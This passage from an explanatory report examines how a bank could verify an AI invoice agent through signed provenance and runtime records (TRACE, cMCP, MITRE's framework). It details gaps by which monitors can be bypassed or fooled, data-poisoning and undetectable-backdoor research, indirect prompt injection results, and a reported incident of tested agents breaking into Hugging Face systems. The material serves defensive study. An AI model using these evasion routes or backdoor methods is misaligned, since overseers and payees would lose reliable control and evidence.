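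Controlling credentials may be more practical than closing every route. *Proof of Execution* shows that the trace will contain every effect within its declared boundary if only the effector's credentials can produce those effects and the recorder acknowledges each one before it occurs. An agent with a browser, for example, can't make a payment without the password. The guarantee fails if the password leaks. According to Microsoft, the toolkit does not track which passwords or access tokens an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends, so an agent given an email token for one task could still use it during the next.

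In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a security evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face. If any of their steps bypassed the monitored tools, a record limited to those tools could have omitted those steps even if every signature in it was valid.

An auditor can look for such omissions by comparing the monitor's record with an independent record of the effects. If the monitor approved four payments and the bank statement shows five, the agent or someone else made a payment that bypassed the monitor. The toolkit's log records whether the software allowed an action but not whether the action succeeded, and the comparison can also show that.

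For payments, the bank can go further and prevent the omission. The company could create a signing key inside a TEE that runs the approved monitor, and the bank could agree to accept payment instructions only if they are signed with that key. A payment from the agent's browser would then fail, even if the agent had found a password. For accounts at that bank, the bank would no longer need proof that the company's systems contain no other payment route. If the €20,000 limit applies across several banks, the banks would all have to use the same monitor or share their totals.

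The rule about customer data is much harder to enforce this way, because no single organisation receives everything that leaves the company. The agent can reach thousands of mail servers and websites, and none of them will require a signature from the company's monitor. The company can force all traffic through its own gateway and keep a log there, but it controls that gateway too. The bank would need attested evidence of both the agent and the network's configuration, and it would still have to trust the company not to run another agent on a different network.

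## How are provenance and runtime evidence combined into one verdict?

The invoice company can now collect evidence from several sources. The model's developer signs a manifest of the weights, a build service signs a statement about the agent's software, the processor signs a report of what the server loaded, and a monitor signs its decision on each payment. The bank only wants to know whether to accept the next payment, but first someone has to check that all this evidence concerns the same agent at the same time. Otherwise, the company could combine a good hardware report from one server with a clean payment record from another.

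TRACE, a 2026 draft, defines a single record that holds the evidence, and MITRE's draft framework from the same year defines how to turn evidence into a verdict.

### What a TRACE record contains

OPAQUE, the company behind the Weight Custody Manifest, originated TRACE and presented it in June 2026. In August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed the format and that the foundation would govern it. The foundation describes TRACE as joint work by OPAQUE, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* calls OPAQUE the developer and the other four supporters. The foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but automated builds download packages too, so this figure is weak evidence of how many companies use the format.

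A TRACE record is an Entity Attestation Token (EAT), the IETF's standard format for signed claims about a device or program. TRACE also reuses SPIFFE, a standard for naming running programs and giving them short-lived credentials, and SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), an IETF architecture for transparency logs. It uses SLSA for build provenance and EAR, a draft IETF format, for the verifier's result.

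The sample record for version 0.1 happens to describe a payments agent:

| Part of the record | Value in the sample | Reused standard | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Payments processor, production | SPIFFE | The agent's credential for this name |
| Model | Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-6, and a digest of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX | A signed digest from the model's developer |
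| Hardware | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | RATS | The chip's signed report and the expected measurement |
| Policy | Digest, version 1.2.0, mode "enforce" | None | The agreed policy file |
| Data class | Confidential | None | The data and the rules for classifying it |
| Tool calls | Digest of the transcript, three calls | MCP or A2A, protocols for agents | The full transcript |
| Build provenance | SLSA level 2, builder, digest | SLSA | The builder's signed statement |
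| Verdict | "Affirming", with the verifier's address | EAR | The verifier's signed result |
| Log entry | Address in a public registry | SCITT | A proof that the log contains the entry |
| Signing key | A public key | EAT | A hardware report that commits to this key |

An outsider can verify a field only with the material in the last column, although *TRACE* calls each field independently verifiable. The sample verdict contains one word and two addresses but not the verifier's signature, so the bank would have to obtain the signed result or examine the evidence itself. The hardware entry gives an address at AMD's certificate service. A certificate from there helps check the chip's signature but does not contain the expected measurement of the agent's software.

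The dates in the sample do not match either. Its issue time corresponds to 23 June 2025, while the name of its log entry contains 23 June 2026. The mismatch is harmless in an example, but a verifier that limited the age of records would have to reject the sample.

The record format is still changing. TRACE's reference implementation is cMCP, a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls. *cMCP* (2026), the software's package page from June, gives the format as version 0.1. AgenTrust's *cMCP* (2026), a later description of the project, gives version 0.2 and adds a list of calls with each call's tool name, data class and decision. Both call the software a preview that may change before version 1.0.

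### The model's digest and its training data

Agents often call tools through MCP, the Model Context Protocol. With cMCP, the agent sends each call to the gateway instead of the tool. The gateway runs in a TEE and checks the call against rules written in Cedar, a policy language. It then allows the call, blocks it, or removes part of the content, and adds the decision to a log whose entries it links by their digests.

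The gateway can record tool calls from this position, but it cannot access the model's weights. The sample record names a closed Anthropic model, so only Anthropic or a cloud provider that holds the weights could compute their digest. The bank would need one of them to sign the digest, along with evidence that this model answered the agent's requests. If the company copies a digest into the record from a configuration file, the gateway's signature shows only what the company entered. AgenTrust's list of the most-used fields in a cMCP record does not include the model.

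The sample has no field for training data. The format's table of reused standards names the AIBOM as the inventory of model components. An AIBOM can list datasets, but the sample contains neither an AIBOM nor a digest of one. The bank could use the weights digest to look for an AIBOM elsewhere, if someone has published one that lists the datasets.

Other parts were also unfinished in the summer. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) reports that OPAQUE's verifiers had worked with genuine evidence from AMD and Intel servers, but the developers were still working on placing each record in a transparency log. They planned to add build provenance for the gateway, support for confidential GPUs and attestation of the tools themselves later. TRACE therefore has fields that its reference implementation could not yet back with evidence.

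Siddique also proposes that generating the evidence be free and open, while vouching for it at scale be a commercial service, like that of certificate authorities for websites. He acknowledges that this could concentrate trust in a few companies. The Linux Foundation governs the format, but the bank would still have to choose a verifier and perhaps pay for one.

### MITRE's three layers

MITRE published the framework by Spina and colleagues as one of four documents for public review. The framework groups the evidence into three layers and splits the runtime layer in two:

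| Layer | Question | Examples of evidence | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Is this a genuine TEE with known good firmware? | Hardware report, boot measurements, firmware version | Pass, fail |
| Image | Is the loaded software exactly what someone intended to load? | Digests, signatures, component lists | Pass, fail |
| Runtime, kernel | Has anyone changed the kernel since boot? | Digest of the table of system calls, list of loaded modules | Pass, alert, fail |
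| Runtime, application | Does the program behave as expected? | New processes, network connections, patterns of system calls | Pass, alert, fail |

Provenance affects the verdict mainly through the image layer, whose reference values come from supply chain records. The verifier checks that every listed component is present in the declared version. It also compares the list with Linux's log of loaded programs to find any loaded programs that are not listed.

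Spina and colleagues also consider an insider with valid access who tries to approve compromised software. In their design, the platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel, the operating system and the monitoring software, and the customer cannot override them. The customer sets the reference values for its own application and its expected behaviour. In the invoice case, the company is the customer, so a pass could mean only that the agent matches the company's own description of it. The bank would have to see and approve the company's values first.

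The framework then combines the verdicts. If a pass ranks lowest and a fail highest, the rule amounts to taking the worst result from the active layers:

$$V = \max(v_{\text{platform}}, v_{\text{image}}, v_{\text{kernel}}, v_{\text{application}})$$

A single failure immediately ends the machine's trusted status. If there is an alert but no failure, the machine keeps that status and the organisation relying on it receives a notification. The draft's decision table omits the combination of a kernel alert and an application failure, but the only sensible reading is that it counts as a failure.

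An operator can leave out whole layers, so a deployment that checks only the platform and the image can pass overall without any runtime evidence, although it must disclose which layers are active. Operators can also run behaviour checks in a learning mode, where deviations cause alerts but never failures. Before accepting a pass from the invoice company, the bank should therefore ask which layers are active and whether the company ever left learning mode.

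The kernel checks also have a known gap, because an attacker with enough privileges inside the TEE can attach hooks that redirect kernel functions without changing the system call table or module list. Under the framework, thorough implementations should list all active hooks, and the others must disclose that they don't.

In most descriptions of remote attestation, the verifier is a separate service. Spina and colleagues instead put the component that examines the evidence inside or next to the TEE and send out only its signed result. This keeps details of the kernel's memory private and avoids exporting gigabytes of data at every check. But the bank never gets the raw evidence, so it has to trust the measured software that examined it and the reference values that software used.

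### How recent is the evidence?

The framework recommends collecting runtime evidence every 60 seconds by default. If someone tampers with the server at a random moment, the next collection comes 30 seconds later on average, which is ample time to make a payment. Regular checks limit how long a compromised agent can operate, but the bank also needs evidence tied to each payment.

By default, cMCP treats its hardware attestation as fresh for 24 hours. After that it either stops or only issues a warning, depending on the settings. It also signs just one record by default, at the end of each session. By then the payments would already have gone out, so the invoice company would have to turn on the option to sign a record for every call.

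A recent record can still be a replay. The sample TRACE record has an issue time but no nonce. If the bank accepted any record less than a minute old, the company could attach the same genuine record to two payments. EAT has a nonce field, and Spina and colleagues require a nonce, or an equivalent, in the hardware report. In their framework, a component called the publisher signs the results and is responsible for keeping them fresh and preventing replay.

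For payments, the record also has to identify the transaction. The bank could send a nonce $n$, and the gateway could sign a record that includes

$$b = H(n \,\|\, p)$$

where $p$ is the exact payment instruction. The bank would then recompute $b$ from the nonce and the instruction it received. A record for €4,800 to one supplier would not work for a second payment, because that payment would have a new nonce. The call list in the newer cMCP records can't replace this value. To protect private data, its entries contain the tool's name, the data class and the decision, but not the amount or recipient.

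### Verifying one payment

Suppose the invoice company runs a signed open model in a confidential virtual machine. The serving software hashes the weights as it loads them, and a gateway in the same machine passes on the digest and signs a TRACE record for every call. cMCP cannot yet attest all of this because its GPU support is still to come. The agent now tries to pay a registered supplier €4,800, its third payment of the day.

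The bank has already agreed the reference values with the company. They include the digests of the weights, the policy file and the tool catalogue, which lists the approved tools. The bank's verifier then works through the record:

1. It confirms that it supports the record's version and that the signature matches the public key in the record. This alone proves little, because anyone can create a key pair, put the public key in a record and sign it.
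2. It follows the certificates in the hardware report to the chip maker, compares the measurement with the approved one, and checks that the report commits to the record's public key. It now has evidence that approved software holds the signing key.
3. It recomputes $b$ from its own nonce and the payment instruction, and checks the issue time.
4. It checks that the agent holds the SPIFFE credential for the company's production invoice agent.
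5. It compares the weights digest with the developer's signed manifest.
6. It compares the policy digest with that of the agreed file and checks that the mode is "enforce".
7. It checks the digest of the tool catalogue, then recomputes the digests that link the entries in the log of tool calls.
8. It checks the builder's signature on the SLSA statement and whether that statement covers the gateway software that is running.
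9. It asks the log for proof that it contains the record, and signs a result for the bank.

In the second step, the verifier should also check which platform produced the report. cMCP's software mode, meant for testing, produces records with valid signatures but no hardware report. In AgenTrust's description, automatic hardware detection checks for a TPM before AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX, although the same document rates the TPM's assurance as medium and the other two as high. A server with a TPM and one of the others could therefore produce the weaker evidence unless the company selects the platform itself.

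The SPIFFE credential by itself is not hardware evidence, because SPIRE, the reference software for issuing such credentials, normally relies on platform metadata and scheduling information. Spina and colleagues suggest issuing the credential only to machines that currently pass attestation, which would make it a useful summary of earlier checks.

The mode matters because the policy digest is the same in all three of cMCP's modes. In advisory mode, the gateway logs a denial but lets the call proceed. In silent mode, it evaluates the rules but neither logs nor blocks anything. Both modes are useful during setup, but either would let a €49,000 payment go through even with the correct policy loaded.

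For the log check, the signed record contains the log's last digest and the number of calls, which is three. If the company changes or removes an earlier entry before showing the log to the bank, the recomputed digest will differ from the signed one.

The eighth step requires someone to build the virtual machine from the signed package and publish the resulting measurement, because the package digest in the SLSA statement never directly matches the hardware measurement. The digest identifies the software package, while the hardware measurement covers everything that went into the virtual machine's launch.

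All the checks pass, and the bank accepts the payment. It now has good evidence that an approved gateway with the agreed rules allowed this payment, but it has not itself confirmed the daily total. Cedar rules evaluate one request at a time, so another component has to supply the amount already paid. This matters more under the July 2026 version of MCP, which is stateless, so any server instance can handle any request. Siddique writes that no single component then has a complete view of the interaction. A company with two gateways would have two valid logs, and each might contain only half of the day's payments.

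### Changing one thing at a time

The same record format gives different results when something goes wrong:

| Change | Check that fails | How the change could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| The company swaps the weights for a cheaper model | Model digest | The digest comes from a configuration file, not from the loaded weights |
| It loads last year's policy, with a €10,000 limit | Policy digest | The bank still accepts the old digest |
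| It replaces the tool that looks up suppliers | Tool catalogue digest | The new tool runs behind the old catalogue entry |
| Someone poisons a training dataset before the developer signs it | None | Every digest and signature is correct |
| An email makes the agent pay a fraudulent invoice from a registered supplier | None | The payment follows every rule |

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tested similar changes in a simulation of organisations whose agents work together. The researchers ran 14 attacks on agents with five different language models, with up to 75 trials for each attack and setting. A panel of language models judged whether the defences had stopped each attack.

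Without a check on the model, the defences never stopped the model swap, because the replacement, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the work and nothing in its behaviour looked suspicious. Once the monitor compared the running model with the approved one, it stopped the swap every time. Checking the tools raised the success rate against a tampered tool from 81% to 100%, and checking the system prompt raised it against altered instructions from 27% to 100%.

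These results show that the comparisons work when their inputs are true. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated checks are unsigned, and argue that a signature would add nothing in the simulation because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. The invoice company and its bank are separate parties, so a signature would matter a great deal for them.

The released ATI software does use signed EATs. The calling organisation's certificate authority puts the approved model, tool list and prompt digest into the agent's identity token, and each request carries a signed report of what is currently running. The receiving organisation compares the two. But the caller's own host produces the report, and its certificate authority supplies the approved values. The bank could therefore detect an intruder who changed the agent on an otherwise sound server, but not a dishonest company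 that swapped the model and issued a new token to match. The 14 attacks ran on the simulation, not on the released software.

The outdated policy is the simplest of these cases, as long as the verifier compares digests. A version number is not enough, because the company could write "1.2.0" in any file. During an update, the bank may need to accept both the old and new digests briefly, and it should set an end date for the old one.

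A replaced tool is harder to detect. Suppose the gateway uses a lookup tool to determine whether a supplier is registered, and the company replaces it with one that returns "yes" for every supplier. If the company registers the new tool in the catalogue, the catalogue's digest changes and the check fails. But the tool's server is outside the gateway's TEE, so if the company changes only the program on that server, every check passes and the gateway correctly applies the rule to a false answer. ATI's simulation has a similar limit, since it identifies the approved tool by its module and function names, which an edit inside the function would leave unchanged.

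None of the checks can detect the poisoned dataset, because it was poisoned before anyone computed a reference value. The developer trained on the poisoned files, listed their correct digests and signed the resulting weights, so the server is running exactly the model the developer released. In his draft on signed model outputs, Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model. He writes that this holds for models of any size, which no experiment could fully establish. But 250 documents can be a tiny share of even a small model's training data.

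Given the injected instruction, the approved model runs under the approved policy and makes a permitted payment. Prompt injection failed in 52% of trials with ATI's four blocking defences and in 51% without them. The researchers say that none of these defences targets prompt injection. The result depended almost entirely on the language model. Two of the five models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it 93% of the time.

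MITRE's runtime layer would not detect the fraudulent payment either. It could raise an alert if the agent started an unknown program or connected to an unfamiliar server. But it doesn't inspect the content of permitted connections, and the agent pays through its usual connection to the bank. Spina and colleagues accept that an attacker who stays within expected behaviour will not trigger these checks.

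### Proposed standards for agent records

Several Internet-Drafts, proposals that anyone can submit to the IETF, cover evidence about agents, but none is a standard. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), mentioned earlier, proposes a common structure for recording what happens in an agent conversation. It uses RATS evidence to support claims about how the recording took place, and SCITT to make the record auditable afterwards.

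In IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a proxy on the MCP connection produces a signed receipt for each decision on a tool call. The receipt includes the tool's name, the decision and the time, but not prompts or sensitive parameters. For the invoice agent, this would keep customer data out of the receipt but might also leave out the amount, in which case the bank would need a further link to the payment.

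The draft *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) instead assigns agents to trust tiers and attaches a score for their runtime behaviour to their identity. Other systems can use the score to decide where to route requests. A score is easy to act on, but it combines different problems in one number, so the bank would still need the detailed results to find out whether an agent had an outdated policy or a changed model.

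Sharif's draft traces provenance back the furthest. It defines a chain of attestations from the training data to a model's output, in which each attestation contains the hash of the previous one. An auditor could start from a payment and follow the chain back to the model and then to its datasets.

### Finding past records after a recall

A publisher may discover a fault in a dataset long after developers have trained models on it. Suppose that in November, the publisher of a collection of business emails finds that someone planted examples that teach a model to treat a certain phrase as approval to pay. The bank wants to know which of the payments it accepted came from agents built on this dataset.

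The links in Sharif's chain go from later records to earlier ones, but the bank has to search in the other direction. It can follow every stored record back to its datasets, or use an index that lists the models built on each dataset.

Let $D$ be the faulty dataset. The search starts with the models whose provenance records list it and then adds every model derived from them:

$$M_0 = \{m : D \in \mathrm{data}(m)\}$$

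$$M_{k+1} = M_k \cup \{m : \mathrm{parents}(m) \cap M_k \ne \varnothing\}$$

The second step repeats until it finds no new models. If $M$ is the final set, the affected runtime records are

$$R = \{r : \mathrm{weights}(r) \in M\}$$

where $\mathrm{weights}(r)$ stands for the weights digest in record $r$. The weights digest connects the two kinds of evidence, because it appears both in the provenance record and in the runtime record.

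If the invoice company used four models during the year, the search might give these results:

| Date of payment | Model in the runtime record | What its provenance record contains | Does the search find the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Base model | Lists the faulty dataset | Yes |
| 9 July | Fine-tune of the base model | Names the base model as its parent | Yes |
| 14 August | Quantised copy of the fine-tune | Names no parent | No, although the model is affected |
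| 2 September | Closed model behind an API | Lists no datasets | No, and the bank can't tell whether it should |

The bank can't treat the last two results as clearance. Most model records on Hugging Face list no training datasets, so a search based on public metadata would have few models to work with. Someone would have to ask the makers of the other models which datasets they used. The dataset's digest may also differ between versions, and a developer who used only part of the collection may have recorded a digest of that part.

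The bank should also keep the full runtime record for every payment it accepts, because the company might lose or delete its own copies. TRACE's public registry stores anchors for these records, but if an anchor is only a digest, nobody can search it for the model's name.

Old signatures may also become less reliable. In the Linux Foundation's announcement, Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute says the institute is contributing protection against quantum computers so that records stay trustworthy for as long as organisations must keep them. The elliptic-curve signatures in the TRACE sample and in cMCP lack this protection.

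To stop further payments by agents that run the affected models, the bank removes the models' digests from its reference values. The model check will then fail the next time one of these agents requests a payment. If the bank relies on a verifier's earlier result instead of checking each payment, an affected agent can keep making payments until that result expires.

The search produces a list of payments to review, most of which may be legitimate. The bank could start with the payments whose invoice or email contains the planted phrase, and ask the company whether the goods arrived.

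## How much does a model's origin say about what an agent will do?

A recall like this is worthwhile only if a model's origin affects what an agent does. The bank would refuse payments from every agent built on the faulty dataset, although most of them may never have misbehaved. It would still accept payments from agents with clean records, including any that later misbehave.

### What a sound record does for the bank

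The best argument for provenance is that test results apply only to the weights that were tested. Suppose an independent tester sends the invoice agent's model 500 invoices with hidden instructions, and the model ignores the instructions in 490 of them. The bank learns nothing from this if the company has quietly switched to a cheaper model. If the same digest appears in the test report, the developer's manifest and the runtime record, the company hasn't switched models, and the bank can rely on someone else's test of a model it can't inspect.

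Digests also reduce retesting after a change. If the company only adds a supplier to its list, the weights, system prompt and agent software keep their digests, and there is little reason to repeat the tests of hidden instructions. If the developer fine-tunes the model, the weights have a new digest, and the cautious choice is to repeat every test. Without digests, the bank would have to ask for a full set of tests after every update or trust the company's account of what changed.

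In both cases, the digest is useful because somebody tested the model. A complete record adds much less if nobody did.

### Poison in a truthful record

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how much bad data it takes to plant a backdoor. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A poisoned model would write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish.

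The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. If the other documents were about as long, an inspector would have to find 250 among roughly 155 million. The dataset's publisher could sign an accurate record without knowing that the dataset contained the attack documents.

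The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

The experiments do not show whether 250 documents would be enough to make an agent approve fraudulent invoices, which is a much more complex behavior than producing gibberish, or whether they would be enough for models above 13 billion parameters. Later training can also weaken the effect. In Souly and colleagues' tests, further training on clean text slowly made a backdoor less reliable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a different poison, planted in public discussions to make models prefer a particular answer. After instruction tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less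 than 15%. These are very small models, though, and a shifted preference may fade more easily than a backdoor.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Unlike a page of gibberish, some contamination in training data gives an inspector nothing to recognise. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes a 2025 finding by Cloud and colleagues that a student can pick up its teacher's preferences from unrelated data, an effect known as subliminal learning. Cloud's team told a teacher to love owls and had it write number sequences. Students trained on the filtered numbers chose the owl as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way.

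van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three open models and added new traits. When the teacher's trait was a fondness for Trump, a Qwen2.5-7B student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary numbers. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell an animal-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral8B.

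Gisler and colleagues showed that natural language can transmit traits too. They asked a teacher model, a GPT-4.1 nano with a preference for dolphins, to paraphrase sentences faithfully, then trained a student copy of the same model on the paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the sentences had nothing to do with animals, and by 18 when they insulted dolphins. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found transmission in all eight of its new fine-tuning tasks, though not for every animal. Testing a student only for the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often also acquire related traits.

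Researchers disagree about how far subliminal learning extends. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. In most experiments, the teacher and student started from the same model, so a developer might hope to avoid the problem by using a teacher from another model family.

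In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pick up a hidden preference from training data written by a model from another family. They had Gemma-3-12B write concise answers to ordinary prompts while secretly favouring a target such as Ronald Reagan, then removed every answer that hinted at the target. After training on what remained, Qwen3-14B named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of answers and Llama-3.1-8B in 74%. Models trained on clean answers never named him. The attack survived all 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer.

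But most of these datasets consisted entirely of poisoned answers. When the researchers diluted them, success depended on the poisoned share, whereas in Souly and colleagues' work it depended on the number of poisoned documents. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large part of the fine-tuning data, which makes provenance more useful here than against 250 poisoned web pages. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. This requires the dataset's record to name the teacher model and preferably include its system prompt. A record with only the publisher, licence and digest could be entirely accurate and still give no warning of those traits.

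### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some kinds of model, even a very careful expert can't find every backdoor by examining the finished model. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

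Their first theorem covers anyone who can query the classifier but can't look inside it. The malicious trainer adds a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the small details of an application, such as the last digits of the requested amount. A valid signature changes the decision. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography also assumes this. Someone who reads the classifier's code might still notice the check.

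The second theorem gives the inspector all the weights and the training data, but it applies to a narrower class of models. One of them is a simple network that computes

$$h(x) = \mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

for an application $x$. The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$ from the data. A malicious trainer instead draws each $g_i$ so that its product with a secret vector $k$ is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an application then shifts every cosine by half a turn. All the cosines change sign, and so does the decision.

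The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. If they are, no efficient method can distinguish the doctored vectors from truly random ones. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.

This matters for training records because the malicious trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and falsifies only the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a client who demands proof of the correct algorithm and data could still receive a backdoored model. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or check where they came from. Choi and colleagues' method of deriving the seed from the dataset would help, since it leaves the trainer little freedom to choose the random numbers.

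The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer of random features, so it does not show that anyone can do this to the invoice agent's model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor could survive the gradient descent that normally follows random initialisation. But the theorem does mean that no one can promise, in general, that inspection will find every backdoor.

In theory, defenders have a better chance against backdoors planted through poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. The attacker's training run must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure.

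Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the attackers' models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy and the defenders' with 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a rule as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, neither group did better than chance.

A defender may have no triggers to learn from until somebody has used the backdoor. Even so, the two results together clarify the purpose of proofs of training. A proof that covered the code, the data and the random numbers would stop an attacker from tampering with the random numbers or editing the weights directly, which is how several known cryptographic backdoors are inserted. An attacker could still poison the data, but a defender who obtained enough triggers could usually work out the rule behind them. Kaneko's result does not cover training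 inputs that the attacker has optimised around a secret key.

### One digest, many behaviours

Even a model without a backdoor does not have a single behaviour that a digest could identify. The agent's next action $a_t$ depends on more than the weights $W$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_W(\,\cdot \mid s, T, m_t, c_t)$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $T$ the set of tools, $m_t$ the agent's memory and $c_t$ the text it has just read. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws the action at random, with probabilities $\pi_W$. The company can publish digests of $s$ and $T$ as well, but $m_t$ and $c_t$ change with every invoice. If the agent saved a false note in March about a supplier's new bank account, it could send a payment to the wrong account in June even though the weights, prompt and tools had not changed.

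The system prompt alone can make a large difference to a model's behavior. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. The fine-tuned model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with an empty system prompt, not far above the 8.9% before fine-tuning.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained chains of ten models, each on numbers written by the one before. The original teachers expressed a love of owls in every answer, but the rate fell to 55.6% after one step and 21.1% after ten. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, so a test of their answers without that prompt would have missed the trait. Measurements of the models' internal activity still detected it on every test question.

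Outsiders write much of what the invoice agent reads, and some of them may be attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect agents through emails, files and web pages. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent take the harmful action and, in most scenarios, give the user no hint of it. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

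The attackers could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a criminal would usually lack. However, the rates include many attempts that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 they did submit, 12.8% succeeded. An attacker can also keep trying. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 emails would succeed is about 63%.

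The competition used 2025 models, so the rates may not hold for those companies deploy now. Developers have started to automate such tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the security company Gray Swan replays 85 recorded agent sessions and has an attacking model, Shade, write an injection for each. Shade was trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing Shade's results across models.

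### Signing the test result

If behaviour has to be tested, the bank needs to know that the test took place and which model took it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a TEE. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and questions. Neither learns the other's secrets, so the developer can't train the model on the questions. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement that includes

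$$\big(H(M),\, H(C),\, H(D),\, R\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $C$ the test code, $D$ the test data and $R$ the result. A transparency log stores the statement. When a customer later uses the model, another TEE checks that the loaded weights match $H(M)$ and signs each answer together with the prompt and $R$. Laminator and Chantasantitam and colleagues' system also use TEEs to attest facts about a model.

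The prototype ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of Amazon's enclaves, which have no GPU. The researchers compared it with the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU server, using 500 prompts for each of three tests:

| | Enclave, 4-bit copy | GPU server, 16-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
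| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

At these prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. A test of one million tokens would cost $58 and take more than six days on one enclave, compared with $1.20 and about 83 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with GPUs that support confidential computing.

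They also suggest that a developer could have the compressed copy audited, deploy the full model, and present the audit as a valid approximation. The bank should be wary of this because the two versions' general-knowledge scores differ by 7.5 points, partly due to the compression, and a planted attack may work in only one of them. The audit result should come from the deployed copy.

A score of 51.4% on 500 questions has a margin of error of about four points, whether or not the score is signed. None of the three tests involved tools, so a good score would be little evidence of how the model handles payments.

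AgentTrust, an open-source project from Red Hat, tests the whole agent instead. According to Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026), it starts from the agent card, a document in which an agent's developer declares its skills to other agents. AgentTrust uses the card to generate requests within the declared skills, requests clearly outside them, and near misses, which use the same vocabulary but are for a different job. For the invoice agent, these might be requests to pay an approved invoice, book a flight, and forecast next year's spending on a supplier, respectively.

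A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it keeps to the declared skills. AgentTrust then checks the trace to see which tools the agent used. If the agent used a declared tool for a request it should have refused, AgentTrust halves the score for that request. A single call to an undeclared tool reduces the agent's overall score to zero. The trace can therefore expose an agent that refuses a request after using a forbidden tool, or one that answers from memory when it should have looked something up.

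Red Hat's post gives no detection rates or costs, so it is hard to judge how well this works. Red Hat acknowledges that the judging model may share the agent's weaknesses, that the tests cover only single exchanges, and that agents with dozens of tools are difficult to assess. The declared skills are also broader than a policy, so an agent that used its approved email tool to send the customer list to a stranger could pass the tool check.

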